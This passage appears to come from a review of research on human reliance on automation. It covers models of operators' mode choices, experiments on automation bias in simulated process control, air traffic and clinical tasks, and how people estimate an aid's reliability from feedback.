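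Misplaced trust is an appraisal error about the automation, and too little self-confidence is an appraisal error about manual control. Learning from a lucky run of successes also leads to an appraisal error, because the operator comes to overrate the automation. Mere repetition is closer to a recognition error, at least when the operator never thinks of the other mode. A preference for simplicity could lead to either an appraisal error or an action error. An operator who stops looking too soon misjudges the automation, while one who knows that the simpler mode gives worse results and still picks it makes an action error. Sensibly saving effort is not an error, though an observer who ignores effort would record it as an action error.

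Recognition errors do not fit the formula, because it assumes that the operator makes a choice each time. Suppose an operator thinks about the mode on 62 occasions in 100, picks automatic control on 47 per cent of those, and otherwise leaves the switch where it is. The probability of using automatic control is again 0.67 after automatic and 0.29 after manual, even without a repetition term. An experimenter could distinguish forgetting the other option from attachment to the last choice by asking "automatic or manual?" before every trial. The question should stop the repetition if people had merely forgotten the other option, but not if they are attached to their last choice.

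The experimenter could also separate appraisal errors from action errors by asking participants to predict the result of each mode before they choose. If someone predicts a better result from manual control but stays in automatic, overrating the automation cannot explain the choice.

### Designs that separate the causes

An experimenter can separate repetition from bias by assigning the early choices. One randomly chosen group works ten trials in automatic control, the other works ten in manual control, and then both choose freely. Prior trust and dislike of effort should be equal on average in the two groups. With the illustrative numbers, 67 per cent of the first group and 29 per cent of the second would pick automatic control on their first free choice.

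But the groups would also have learned different things, because each saw only one mode at work. The experimenter can correct this by giving them equal information, for example by showing them what the other mode would have done on every trial. Equal practice at manual control beforehand would deal with differences in skill. If the groups still differ, repetition is the best explanation. Finding no difference would be less informative, because people may feel less attached to a choice someone else made for them.

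Changing the default to manual is a milder version of the same test, since people who merely repeat will stay in manual. Switching to automatic has to be almost effortless, or people who want to save effort will stay in manual too.

The number of choices still to come, or the horizon, separates exploration from a wish for simplicity. Exploration should grow with the horizon, just as testing the steering assistance is worth more with many roadworks ahead, but a wish for simplicity need not. Suppose the 0.4 for information in the example comes entirely from exploration. On the last trial, new information can't improve any later choice, so the term drops to 0 and the probability of staying in automatic falls from 0.67 to 0.57. If the 0.4 comes from a wish for simplicity, the probability remains 0.67. Longer sessions are also more tiring, which could itself make automation more appealing, so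 the manual task should be undemanding.

The larger of these effects is much easier to detect. If each person makes one free choice, an experimenter needs about 25 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap between 67 and 29 per cent, but more than 400 per group for the gap between 67 and 57 per cent. Repeated choices from each person would reduce both numbers, but studies with 16 participants, which are common in this field, are still poorly suited to finding the smaller effect.

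### What reliance allows the operator to observe

*Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) presents the most influential model fitted to operators' choices. In decision field theory, a preference builds up over time until it crosses a threshold and the person acts. Gao and Lee extended the theory to a series of decisions, each of which affects what the operator learns before the next.

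The operator in their model holds a belief about how capable the automation is and another about their own manual control. When they can observe a mode, the belief moves towards the truth:

new belief = old belief + (1/b)(true capability − old belief)

Here b is larger when the display conveys less. When they can't observe the mode, the belief drifts back towards its starting value. Trust follows the belief about the automation with a delay, and self-confidence follows the belief about manual control in the same way:

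new trust = (1 − s) × old trust + s × belief + random variation

In the model, an operator's preference for automatic control is their trust in the automation minus their self-confidence. The operator switches to automatic when this difference rises above a threshold θ, switches to manual when it falls below −θ, and otherwise stays in the current mode. With θ = 0.27, for example, two people with the same slight preference of 0.1 for automation can be in different modes because they made different choices earlier. The model therefore produces repeated choices without a separate term for repetition.

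Gao and Lee distinguish two kinds of automation by whether the operator can observe it without using it. An air traffic controller can watch how the radar performs without relying on it, but someone who sorts copies by hand learns nothing about the photocopier's sorting function. In their simulations, this distinction made no difference until the automation had failed and recovered. Operators who could still observe the automation then returned to it, while many of the others stayed in manual control. They suggest that this may explain why only some experiments found a quick return to automation after a fault.

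The data used to test the model came from 24 people who ran the simulated pasteurisation plant in four-minute trials over three days. Faults of growing size affected either the automatic or the manual control. Half the participants heard sounds that reflected the state of the plant, and the others heard meaningless noise. The model accounted for 74 to 79 per cent of the variance in how much operators used automatic control, depending on the condition.

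That fit is less impressive than it looks, because Gao and Lee chose some of the model's six settings by searching for values that matched the same data. They also changed one setting at a time in the condition with the 79 per cent fit, which is more useful for telling the causes apart. With s = 0, which makes preference depend only on its own past and on chance, the fit fell to 38 per cent. Persistence alone therefore explains these operators poorly, since they did respond to faults. With no threshold, the fit fell to 6 per cent, because the simulated operators kept swapping modes while real participants nearly always spent a whole trial in one mode. Setting the initial bias to zero lowered the fit only slightly, to 77 per cent.

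The operators seem to have responded to performance and also tended to stay in their current mode. The threshold can't show why they stayed, because either habit or the effort of switching would produce a threshold. Every trial also began in automatic control, so some of the apparent preference for automation may reflect the default. The comparison is between versions of one model with a single setting changed, rather than competing models that were each fitted separately. Gao and Lee compared their model with other researchers' models only in words.

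### Tests of trust and of learning from reward

*Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021) contains a more direct comparison, using an online study of when people would take over from an automated car. One model held constant a person's belief that the car could handle a given type of incident, while the other let that belief change with trust. The model with trust fitted the data better, with a log-likelihood of −359.37 against −446.83. Researchers often subtract one unit of log-likelihood for each extra parameter in a model, and the gap of 87 is far too large for a few extra parameters to explain.

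This is good evidence that takeover decisions changed along with trust, but weaker evidence that trust caused those decisions, because the only alternative tested was a model in which beliefs never change. A model in which people repeat their last decision, or gradually learn from rewards, would also have had an advantage over it.

*Cognitive Modeling of Automation Adaptation in a Time Critical Task* (Morita, Miwa and colleagues, 2020) compares learning mechanisms by modelling data from 63 people who steered a small vehicle along a winding line on a screen, either with the arrow keys or by letting an automatic controller steer. Some commands failed to reach the vehicle. The success rate was set separately for each mode, between 30 and 70 per cent, giving 25 combinations that each ran for 40 seconds. People used the automatic mode more when its success rate was higher and when the manual rate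 was lower.

Morita and colleagues simulated this with ACT-R, a program that imitates human perception, decisions and key presses with realistic timing. The simulated driver learns the value of each action from its rewards, at a fixed learning rate. The researchers tested four versions, with and without each of two changes. The first change added up rewards over time, so that slow manual key presses did not put manual control at a disadvantage. The second added a "gate", which allowed a switch only if the new mode's learned value was at least as high as the current one's.

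| Version | Variance explained in use of automatic mode | Variance explained in number of switches |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 46% | 43% |
| Gate only | 62% | 61% |
| Rewards added up over time | 79% | 68% |
| Both changes | 94% | 80% |

The results support the idea that operators compare the two modes based on experience, much as they compare trust with self-confidence in Lee and Moray's account. They also favour learning from reward over a constant bias, which could not make people respond to both success rates. The good fit is more convincing than Gao and Lee's because the researchers used the program's standard learning rate instead of adjusting it to the data.

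Even the best version switched modes more often than people did. A tendency to repeat the last choice could explain the difference, but so could rarely reconsidering the mode or disliking the interruption. Morita and colleagues suggest adding emotions such as disappointment. None of their four versions included repetition, exploration or effort as a separate cause, and they judged the fit on averages for each combination, which don't show the order of each person's choices.

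### A model without trust

Measured trust can also emerge from a model that does not represent trust. Blaha, Lebiere and colleagues built such a model in *Cognitive Mechanisms for Calibrating Trust and Reliance on Automation*, for a task with two advisory aids. Sixteen people searched aerial images for a target over 572 trials each. On every trial they chose between an automated arrow, which appeared at once but was right 70 per cent of the time, and a commander's arrow, which was always right but took five seconds to appear. Information about the age of the data or the number of sensors showed when the automated arrow would be wrong.

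The model uses instance-based learning, in which people decide by recalling similar past cases. It stores each trial's cues, the aid chosen and the result, and picks the aid with the shortest expected search time. Each use of a memory adds t^(−0.5) to its strength, where t is the time since that use, so a use 100 seconds ago adds a tenth as much as a use one second ago. Recent trials therefore count most, which can make the model keep choosing an aid that has just done well.

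With the program's standard settings, the model closely matched how often people were right to choose the automated aid. The match was weaker for how often they were right to avoid the aid when they had only one type of cue. After each condition, participants estimated the aid's reliability. On average, their estimates and the model's were both above the true 70 per cent.

One likely reason for the overestimate is that people used the automated aid mostly when the cues were favourable, so they remembered a better record than it had. Researchers with only the ratings might have concluded that excessive trust made people rely on the aid. In the model, reliance and the high estimate both come from remembered cases and a wish to save time. But Blaha and colleagues did not test a rival model, so their data do not show that this account is better than one in which trust causes reliance. The task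 also offered a choice between two aids, and although participants could ignore the arrows and search alone, they could not choose to do so at the start.

### Models of drivers taking over

*Active Inference Models of AV Takeovers* (2025) also models drivers' choices, in this case when they take back control from an automated car. It assumes that people weigh progress towards a goal and reduced uncertainty on one scale. The researchers fitted the model to data from a driving simulation, and it accurately captured when drivers took over. They then compared the model's fitted settings with drivers' reports about themselves. More tired drivers were less certain whether they needed to take over, and drivers with better awareness of the situation had a more precise picture of the road. Drivers with higher trust treated a wider range of road conditions as the same state.

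These links suggest that trust and tiredness may affect how drivers interpret what they see. They don't show that drivers look for information to reduce uncertainty, since the links are correlations with self-reports. The study's summary of its results mentions no competing model, and one based on habit or slowly changing trust might predict the takeover times equally well.

Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, put trust, perceived risk and mental workload into one model. They call it hybrid because these three states vary continuously, while the automation is either on or off. Each state depends on its previous level and on whether the car is in roadworks. The driver uses the automation if

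trust > θ_T, or perceived risk < θ_R, or workload > θ_W

The three thresholds differ between drivers. Sixteen people drove through a simulated town, could switch the automation on or off at will, and rated their trust, perceived risk and workload at intersections. Jeevanandam and Jain fitted the model's 12 parameters separately to each driver. For 13 of the 16, the model was right more than 80 per cent of the time about whether the automation was on. Most people appeared to choose based on trust or perceived risk, and workload mattered for only one.

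However, high accuracy is easy to achieve with drivers who seldom switch. For 3 of those 13, no state crossed a threshold, so the model predicted one mode for the whole drive and was still right at least 89 per cent of the time. Jeevanandam and Jain ran a harder test on the seven drivers whom the model had described best, fitting it to the first half of each drive and predicting the second. The model was right more than 80 per cent of the time for four of them, but only 67, 41 and 36 per cent of the time for the other three.

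The experiment provides little evidence about effort, because drivers had no second task to compete for their attention. It also cannot show what causes over-reliance, because the automation never failed. The researchers did not fit a rival model. Their own model assumes that trust develops in the same way whether the automation is on or off, so it leaves out the process at the centre of Gao and Lee's model.

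*Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) describes a model that predicts when people hand control to an AI or take it back, using signs such as gaze and emotion, along with the time and the complexity of the position in a game. This may be all an engineer needs to time a warning. But someone may look away from a display because they trust the automation, because they are busy, or out of habit, and a model can predict the switch accurately without identifying which reason explains it.

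### Testing information-seeking and repetition together

No experiment appears to have tested information-seeking and repetition together in shared control. The idea that operators over-rely on automation because they both seek simplifying information and repeat what worked before combines separate evidence, most of it from advisory aids, traded control and simple games. Existing models include parts of this idea. The operator in Gao and Lee's model tends to stay in one mode and learns from whatever that mode reveals, but never chooses a mode in order to learn. Kumar and colleagues' bandit model includes exploration but no tendency to repeat choices.

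Testing both explanations together in shared control would need a different measure, because the driver has no switch to press. The experimenter could record whether the driver yields to the motor when it pulls the wrong way, and use an unassisted run through the same bend to estimate how that driver would have steered. For the first ten bends, the experimenter would tell half the drivers to yield and the other half to resist. Half of each group would then see a plain icon showing that the system had found a lane, and the other half would see a picture of the markings it was following, which takes no longer to read than the icon.

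Shared control would help such a test because both groups would feel the motor's push and so learn nearly the same things about it. Exploration would then have little influence, and the experimenter could concentrate on simplicity and repetition. The choice model adds their effects, so the icon should raise the log-odds of yielding by the same amount in both groups. If drivers used to yielding ignored both displays, the icon would affect only those used to resisting. That result would mean that repetition had replaced the search for information, and the model would need a term for the interaction between them.

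## Whether operators fail to check or check and still follow the automation

In a 1992 flight-simulator study, pilots with an engine fire received an instruction from an automated checklist to shut down the engine that was not burning. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, recount that 75 per cent followed the instruction, although other cockpit instruments contradicted it. With a traditional checklist, only 25 per cent made the same mistake. These figures don't show whether the pilots had looked at the other instruments.

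The simplicity view predicts that operators who follow wrong advice will have left some of the contrary evidence unread, because people stop searching once the automation has answered. If they open all of it and follow the advice anyway, stopping the search early can't be the cause.

Dietrich Manzey and colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested this in a series of experiments with the same simulated task, recording what people looked up.

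### The life-support task

Participants supervise the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft, which normally keeps oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits by itself. Occasionally a valve blocks or leaks, or a sensor fails, and an alarm comes on. Participants then have to identify the fault and order the right repair, which takes a minute, and control the affected part by hand until the repair is done. Throughout, they also have to write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears.

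An automated aid diagnoses a fault as soon as the alarm comes on. The simplest version only gives advice. The most automated version also carries out the whole repair once the operator confirms the diagnosis, which makes it supervisory rather than shared control.

The readings that would confirm or contradict the diagnosis stay hidden until the participant clicks on them, and each then appears for ten seconds. The researchers worked out in advance what a participant must do to verify each diagnosis. The simplest faults require two readings, and harder ones require three or four. The hardest require two readings and two test adjustments to the system. The computer logs every click, so the researchers could calculate what share of the necessary readings a participant opened before ordering a repair.

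This gives the kind of standard Moray and Inagaki asked for, but it counts any unopened reading as a shortfall, even if opening it would not have been worth the effort.

### Wrong answers after a full check

The first results fitted the view that operators over-rely on automation because they seek simplifying information. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes two earlier studies from the series, in which 21 and 75 per cent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Those who did had tended to accept the aid's diagnoses without checking them properly. Only a minority of the participants who opened every necessary reading made the error.

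However, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey report in *Misuse of automation* that up to half of the people who followed wrong advice in their group's earlier studies had opened all the information that contradicted it.

In the first of the two experiments published in 2012, such people were the majority. The researchers trained 56 engineering students for a day and divided them into four groups of 14. One group worked without an aid. Of the other three, one had an aid that only gave a diagnosis, one had an aid that also listed actions, and one had an aid that also carried them out. The researchers told these three groups that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check each diagnosis. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one.

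Eighteen of the 42 people with an aid followed it, while 13 of the 14 people without one identified the same fault correctly. How much the aid did made no significant difference to the number of errors.

Participants kept checking. They opened an average of 93.5 per cent of the necessary readings, and this share did not fall significantly over time. They did open fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, which seems a sensible way to save effort. Effort also had a small effect on the necessary checks. Participants completed 97.6 per cent of them for the simplest faults and 91.1 per cent for the hardest, where those with the most automated aid tended to skip the test adjustments.

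Only 7 of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis had skipped a necessary check. The other 11 had opened everything they needed to see that it was wrong. On average, people who missed the error had not checked significantly less than people who caught it. Those who caught it spent longer on each reading than they had during earlier faults, while those who missed it went at their usual pace.

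Some of the 18 might have misread the fault even without an aid. One of the 14 people working alone got it wrong. At that rate, three out of 42 people would make the error, so the aid would account for about 15 of the 18 errors.

### Three possible causes

Skitka considered two causes, incomplete checking and discounting contrary evidence. Manzey and colleagues add a third, that people may look at the evidence without taking it in, much as they can miss something in plain view when their attention is elsewhere.

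The viewing times suggest the third cause for the 11 people who had checked everything, since noticing a contradiction and weighing it up should take longer than usual. But a person could also dismiss a contradiction quickly, so the second experiment tested what people knew when they decided.

In this experiment, 88 engineering students used the most automated version of the aid. The simulation stopped as soon as they accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. The researchers then asked them what the aid had diagnosed, which readings they had opened and how the important readings related to one another. Students should have been able to report the evidence if they had discounted it, but not if they had failed to take it in.

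Of the eleven people who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, six had not opened every necessary reading. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, when it was much lower. Only one person knew about all the contrary evidence and still followed the aid, and he could not give a clear reason. Of the 77 people who rejected the diagnosis, only 4 failed to recall all the necessary readings.

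The false memories of a normal flow could have several causes. These three people may not have registered the number at all and later filled the gap with what the diagnosis implied. They may also have expected a normal flow and misread a low one. Manzey and colleagues think this kind of misreading unlikely, because the participants were well trained and the readings were unambiguous, but the answers fit it equally well. Someone may even have noticed the low flow, followed the aid anyway and then given an answer that made the decision look consistent. The log can't show which explanation is right, because a click shows only that a reading was on the screen, and four people are too few to show how common each cause is.

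Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 people who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened all the available information. The simplicity view, if it means that people stop searching once the aid gives an answer, therefore explains fewer than half of the errors. A broader version, in which people stop thinking but keep clicking out of routine, might explain more of them, but researchers couldn't test it by counting what people look up.

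The effort explanation faces a different difficulty. Checking takes effort both to open the readings and to work out what they mean. Someone who skips both steps saves all of that effort, but someone who opens the readings without interpreting them still spends some and catches no errors. That makes sense only if opening the readings brings some benefit in itself. It may have done so here, because the researchers had told participants to check and paid them a flat 70 euros regardless of performance. Some may have opened the readings just to follow the instructions.

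Misplaced trust would show most clearly as discounting, and the researchers could identify only one case of it. Trust could still make people less attentive earlier on, when they open the readings, which Parasuraman and Manzey's attention account allows for.

### What earlier experience with the aid changed

The tendency to repeat what worked before could also explain why people look at readings without taking them in. In the first experiment, every reading had agreed with the aid for 18 faults in a row, so reading closely had never made a difference. People may have kept opening the readings out of habit but stopped thinking about them. If so, a longer run of correct diagnoses should lead to more errors.

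The second experiment tested this by varying how many correct diagnoses the aid gave before the final wrong one, and whether it had already failed once at the start. The table shows how many people in each group followed the final wrong diagnosis.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Failure at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

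The longer run of success did not produce more errors. Among people who had never seen the aid fail, those with the longer run made fewer errors, though the numbers are small. This counts against the repetition view, at least over the two hours that the longer sessions lasted. But operators build up habits over months or years, as Manzey and colleagues acknowledge.

One early failure had a much clearer effect, reducing the errors from 9 in 44 people to 2 in 44, a statistically significant difference. Both remaining errors came after 20 correct diagnoses, which might mean the effect wears off, but two cases are too few to establish that.

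Checking also did not simply follow trust in the aid. Among those who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, people who had seen an early failure opened 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings and the others opened 92.0 per cent. Trust fell sharply after the failure, then slowly recovered while the aid worked properly, but the extra checking continued. In the group without an early failure, trust rose over the first three blocks and checking did not fall significantly. If current trust alone determined how much people checked, checking should have fallen as trust rose in both groups.

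People may learn only a narrow lesson from a failure. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 people on a similar task. During training, some saw the aid fail to raise an alarm, while the researchers only told the others that failures might occur. Those who had experienced missed alarms later relied less on the alarms and made fewer omission errors, but they did not check the aid's diagnoses more carefully or make fewer commission errors.

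A general loss of trust in the aid should have reduced both kinds of error. The result fits better with trust that is specific to each function, as Lee and See describe. It also fits learning from results, since participants became careful only about the function that had failed.

### Whether advice informs the decision or triggers it

The life-support experiments can't show what happens between seeing a reading and choosing a response, but models of response times can help. In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues had 24 people each judge 2,400 times whether two aircraft on crossing paths would come too close, with eight seconds for each judgement. Participants worked alone on half the trials. On the other half, an advisory aid that was right 90 per cent of the time displayed "conflict" or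 "non-conflict" beside the aircraft. The flight data were always visible, so participants did not have to open anything to see them.

The researchers modelled each judgement as evidence building up towards a threshold, at a separate speed for each answer. Advice can change both speeds:

speed towards the recommended answer = unaided speed + E

speed towards the other answer = unaided speed − I

E stands for excitation, which pushes the person towards the advice, and I stands for inhibition, which holds back the opposing answer. Only excitation can make a person respond to the advice without any evidence from the aircraft.

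Suppose the aircraft are in conflict, and the person answers when the evidence for either answer reaches a threshold of 2 units. Without advice, evidence builds up at 1 unit per second for "conflict" and 0.6 for "non-conflict", so the person correctly answers "conflict" after 2 seconds. Now suppose the aid wrongly advises "non-conflict". If inhibition (I) is 0.2 and excitation (E) is 0, evidence for "conflict" builds up at only 0.8 units per second, and the person still answers correctly, but after 2.5 seconds. If I is 0 and E is 0.5, evidence for "non-conflict" builds up at 1.1 and reaches the threshold first, so the person answers wrongly after 1.8 seconds. With that much excitation, someone who ignored the aircraft completely would give the aid's answer after 4 seconds, but with inhibition alone they would never reach an answer.

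The results looked mostly like inhibition. Participants were right 89 per cent of the time without advice, 94 per cent with correct advice and 73 per cent with wrong advice. Correct advice did not speed up their correct answers, but wrong advice slowed them from about 2.0 to 2.5 seconds. When Strickland and colleagues fitted the model, inhibition was much larger than excitation. The participants had evidently used the flight data, and the advice had made it harder for evidence against the aid to determine their answers.

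This finding suggests another interpretation of the viewing times in the life-support task. Manzey and colleagues took longer viewing as a sign that the people who caught the error had noticed a contradiction. In the air-traffic model, a person who overrules wrong advice takes longer because evidence against the advice builds up more slowly. The model also can't distinguish discounting information from looking at it without taking it in, because either could slow the build-up.

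It does test whether people stop looking sooner once an aid has given an answer. If they do, their threshold, the amount of evidence they need before responding, should be lower with the aid than without it. The thresholds hardly differed. They were slightly lower with the aid in the second of two sessions, but not by enough to affect performance much.

Whether the participants relied on the aid too much depends on whether they are judged by accuracy or by points. The aid raised their accuracy from 89 to about 92 per cent. But the payment scheme gave one point for a correct answer and took away nine for accepting wrong advice and one for most other errors. On these average figures, participants with the aid would score about 373 points in a block of 600 trials. If they had ignored it and stayed at 89 per cent, they would have scored about 415. Judged by points, they relied on the aid slightly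 too much, but they could not have worked this out, because they knew only that accepting wrong advice lost many more points than other errors, not how many more.

The heavy penalty may also explain why excitation was so weak, since always following the aid would have earned nothing. The aid's reliability also matters. In the later study by Strickland and colleagues, people added advice directly to the evidence when the aid was right 95 per cent of the time, but treated an aid that was right 75 per cent of the time mainly as an adviser. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* describes a general shift towards excitation once the aid is more reliable than the person.

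That shift is reasonable, because a better adviser deserves more weight. Support for the trust explanation is mixed. The later study linked trust to this direct use of advice, but trust ratings in the earlier study were not significantly related to how much people gained or lost from the aid.

People are not always less careful with advice from a machine. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) asked 46 online participants to agree or disagree with advice about whether X-rays showed a fracture. The advice supposedly came from an AI or from other participants, and was right about two thirds of the time. People agreed with 82 per cent of correct advice and 26 per cent of wrong advice, whichever source they believed it came from. They took 90 milliseconds longer to respond to the AI's advice. In the paper's model,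 this was due to a higher threshold, meaning that they wanted more evidence before answering. However, the task asked people to judge the advice itself, which probably made them more critical than an operator with a fault to repair.

### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish between weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, people follow an automated cue without consulting readily accessible evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, they follow the cue although they are aware of such evidence. A competent person in the role must be able to recognise, with reasonable effort, that the evidence contradicts the cue, so operators with an impossible workload are excused. Jovchevski and colleagues regard the weak form as plausibly negligent. They attribute the strong form to excessive trust and describe it as deference, because the person treats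 the system as having more authority than their own judgement.

The second life-support experiment tests this distinction well because the researchers asked people what they knew. Of the 11 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, six fit the weak form and one the strong form. The other four fit neither, because they had consulted the evidence but were not aware of what it showed. Jovchevski and colleagues sometimes define the strong form as *attending* to the evidence, which might include these four. But then strong bias would no longer imply deference, because people can't overrule evidence they haven't noticed.

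Their main example of the strong form is a 2025 study by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue, first alone and then with an AI's advice. In 67 of 560 estimates, the experts adopted advice that contradicted their own assessment. This improved 29 estimates and made 38 worse. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as automation bias, about 7 per cent of all estimates. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

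Jovchevski and colleagues argue that a person's confidence has no bearing on whether their trust in an AI is well calibrated. This is their reply to the objection that an unsure expert may be right to defer to a good AI. They imagine a loan officer who judges an applicant creditworthy but isn't confident. An AI labels the applicant high-risk, and the officer defers to it because it has usually been accurate, even though the officer knows its training data included too few people with irregular incomes like this applicant's. If the decision turns out to be wrong, they argue, it was biased despite the officer's lack of confidence.

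The example shows that deferring can be a mistake even for someone who is unsure. But the officer's mistake is ignoring a known weakness of the system, which would be a mistake even if the AI were right. The pathology figures have the same problem as other counts of accepted wrong advice, because a single tendency to defer may have produced both the 29 improvements and the 38 errors.

A 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues comes closer to showing that people follow automation against their own judgement. Participants in a trust game used another player's record to judge how likely that player was to cooperate, and then received advice. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6 per cent of a control group cooperated anyway. When advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to cooperate, 44 per cent did, while the same kind of advice from an expert had no significant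 effect. These participants had already considered the evidence and formed a view, so neither inattention nor a failure to check explains the change. Trust in the AI is the most likely reason, though more than half still followed their own judgement.

People who have already made up their minds can also resist wrong advice fairly well. In one condition of *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, the AI's answer appeared only when it contradicted the participant's own. Participants kept their answer in 84 per cent of cases where they had been right and the AI was wrong, and switched in 59 per cent of cases where they had been wrong and the AI was right. The participants in the life-support task saw the aid's diagnosis before they opened any readings, so many of them may never have formed a competing judgement of their own.

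## Whether seeing the automation fail corrects over-reliance

In the life-support task, people who had seen the aid fail once were much less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis later. This suggests that letting operators see the automation fail is a simple remedy for over-reliance. It should work if reliance depends on learning from reward or on trust, but not if operators merely repeat their last choice.

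All these predictions assume that the operator knows about the failure. Suppose the automation fails once in 100 uses and only a check reveals the failure. An operator who checks every time will find a failure about every 100 uses, but an operator who checks one time in ten will find one only about every 1,000 uses. Someone who keeps relying on the automation after an unseen failure has had no reason to change, even if the behavior looks like habit.

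Operators can miss a failure, or notice it and excuse it. A driver who feels the steering assistance pull towards the cones in roadworks has seen it fail. If it follows an old line on an empty road while the driver is reading a message, the driver may never find out. A driver who notices the wrong pull but blames the painters who left the old line may rely on the system as much as before. Relying on it that much is reasonable on an ordinary motorway, but not at the next roadworks.

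### How people estimate reliability

Researchers used the judgements of 240 students at the University of Western Australia to study how people learn from visible failures. The students classified ships on a map with the help of an advisory aid. After each ship, they learned the right answer and estimated the probability that the aid would be right about the next one. The aid's reliability changed without warning. In one condition, it fell from 90 to 30 per cent for 40 ships and then returned to 90.

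On average, the students' estimates moved toward the aid's true reliability, but they lagged behind it and did not fully catch up. The most recent outcome affected the estimates particularly strongly. To explain this pattern, the researchers compared eight models, including one in which people learn nothing.

In one of the models, people assume the aid's reliability never changes and weight every past outcome equally, so their estimate is close to a plain average. Another uses the delta rule, the earlier rule for learning from reward, but applies it to reliability instead of payoff. Each outcome counts as 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. A loss of 30 can greatly lower a learned payoff, but in an estimate of reliability every failure counts as 0, however much harm it does. With a learning rate of 0.2, one failure lowers an estimate of 95 per cent to 76 per cent.

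The most successful model was a version of the delta rule in which people keep two estimates, one that updates slowly and one that updates quickly. They normally use the slow one, but switch to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold, because a gap that large suggests that the aid has changed.

The table compares the three methods after ten successes in a row, when all the estimates are 100 per cent. The aid then fails three times in four uses before recovering. The settings are invented for illustration. The delta rule has a learning rate of 0.3, and the two-speed version has rates of 0.05 and 0.5 and a threshold of 30 percentage points.

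| Next outcome | Plain average | Delta rule | Two-speed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 91% | 70% | 50% |
| Failure | 83% | 49% | 25% |
| Success | 85% | 64% | 91% |
| Failure | 79% | 45% | 31% |
| Success | 80% | 62% | 87% |
| Success | 81% | 73% | 88% |
| Success | 82% | 81% | 88% |
| Success | 83% | 87% | 89% |

The plain average barely moves after the change, while the delta rule responds quickly and then recovers quickly. Under the two-speed rule, confidence drops sharply after each failure and returns almost to normal after a single success.

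How long someone keeps checking after a failure depends on how they estimate reliability. In the earlier example of when to check, the cut-off was a reliability of about 96.7 per cent. After ten successes and one failure, someone using the plain average would need 20 more successes before they stopped checking, while someone using the delta rule in the table would need only seven. After 1,000 successes, however, a single failure would leave the plain average at 99.9 per cent, so the person using it would not start checking at all. The plain average is better if the failure was bad luck, but if the automation has just become worse, the delta rule is better because it gives more weight to recent results.

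The two-speed model fit best in seven of the eight conditions and second best in the other, after a penalty for its extra parameters. A single learning rate could not account for both the jump after the latest outcome and the slower drift over many ships. A model that weighted all outcomes equally fit poorly because it can't produce that jump.

The students differed considerably, though. Among those whose answers clearly favoured one model, a model with no learning fitted 7 to 47 per cent best, depending on the condition. Some students seem to have taken little notice of the aid's record, even though the screen showed the right answer after every ship. The others may have learned more than operators usually do, because the researchers asked about the aid's reliability after every decision.

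An estimate of reliability also has to affect what people do with the next piece of advice. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, examined this step with 89 people who estimated how much of a display was blue and how much orange. They then saw a machine's estimate, gave a second one of their own and learned the true answer. The averaging in the title is between a person's own estimate and the machine's, not between the machine's past successes and failures. The researchers measured how far people moved:

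weight of advice = (second estimate − first estimate) / (machine's estimate − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the machine, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted its answer. Love and colleagues examined whether people give less weight to advice that is far from their own estimate, as they would if the gap made them doubt the machine. Some people did, and others gave distant advice more weight, as if they doubted themselves. Simple averaging best described the largest group, who moved toward the advice by about the same proportion however far away it was.

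Averaging one's own estimate with the machine's usually works well when both are reasonable, but it gives little protection against large errors. Suppose someone estimates 50 per cent blue and gives the machine's answer a weight of 0.3. If the machine answers 60 per cent, they move to 53. If it answers 95 per cent, which is badly wrong, they move to 63.5. The larger error misleads them more, even though it should be easier to spot.

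### Learning without feedback

Many operators never learn whether the automation was right. They can notice only that it disagrees with them. If a task has two possible answers, and the person's errors are independent of the automation's, the chance of a disagreement is

P(disagree) = h(1 − r) + (1 − h)r

Here h is the person's accuracy when working alone and r is the automation's reliability. Someone who is right 70 per cent of the time (h = 0.7) will disagree with a machine that guesses (r = 0.5) in half of cases, and with a perfect machine (r = 1) in 30 per cent. Someone who is only guessing will disagree with either machine half the time, so they cannot judge its reliability from how often they disagree with it.

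An online experiment with 98 people shows how hard this kind of learning is. Participants judged whether images contained more blue or more orange squares, with the colours split only 51 to 49. An automated aid gave its answer before each image appeared for 1.2 seconds. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent for one group and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for the other, in steps of ten points. The researchers had warned participants that the aid's accuracy might vary, but gave them no feedback. Participants rated their trust in the aid every ten trials.

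Trust fell both when the aid got worse, though with a delay, and when it got better. People in the improving group trusted the aid less in the last 50 trials, when it was perfect, than at the start, when it was no more accurate than guessing.

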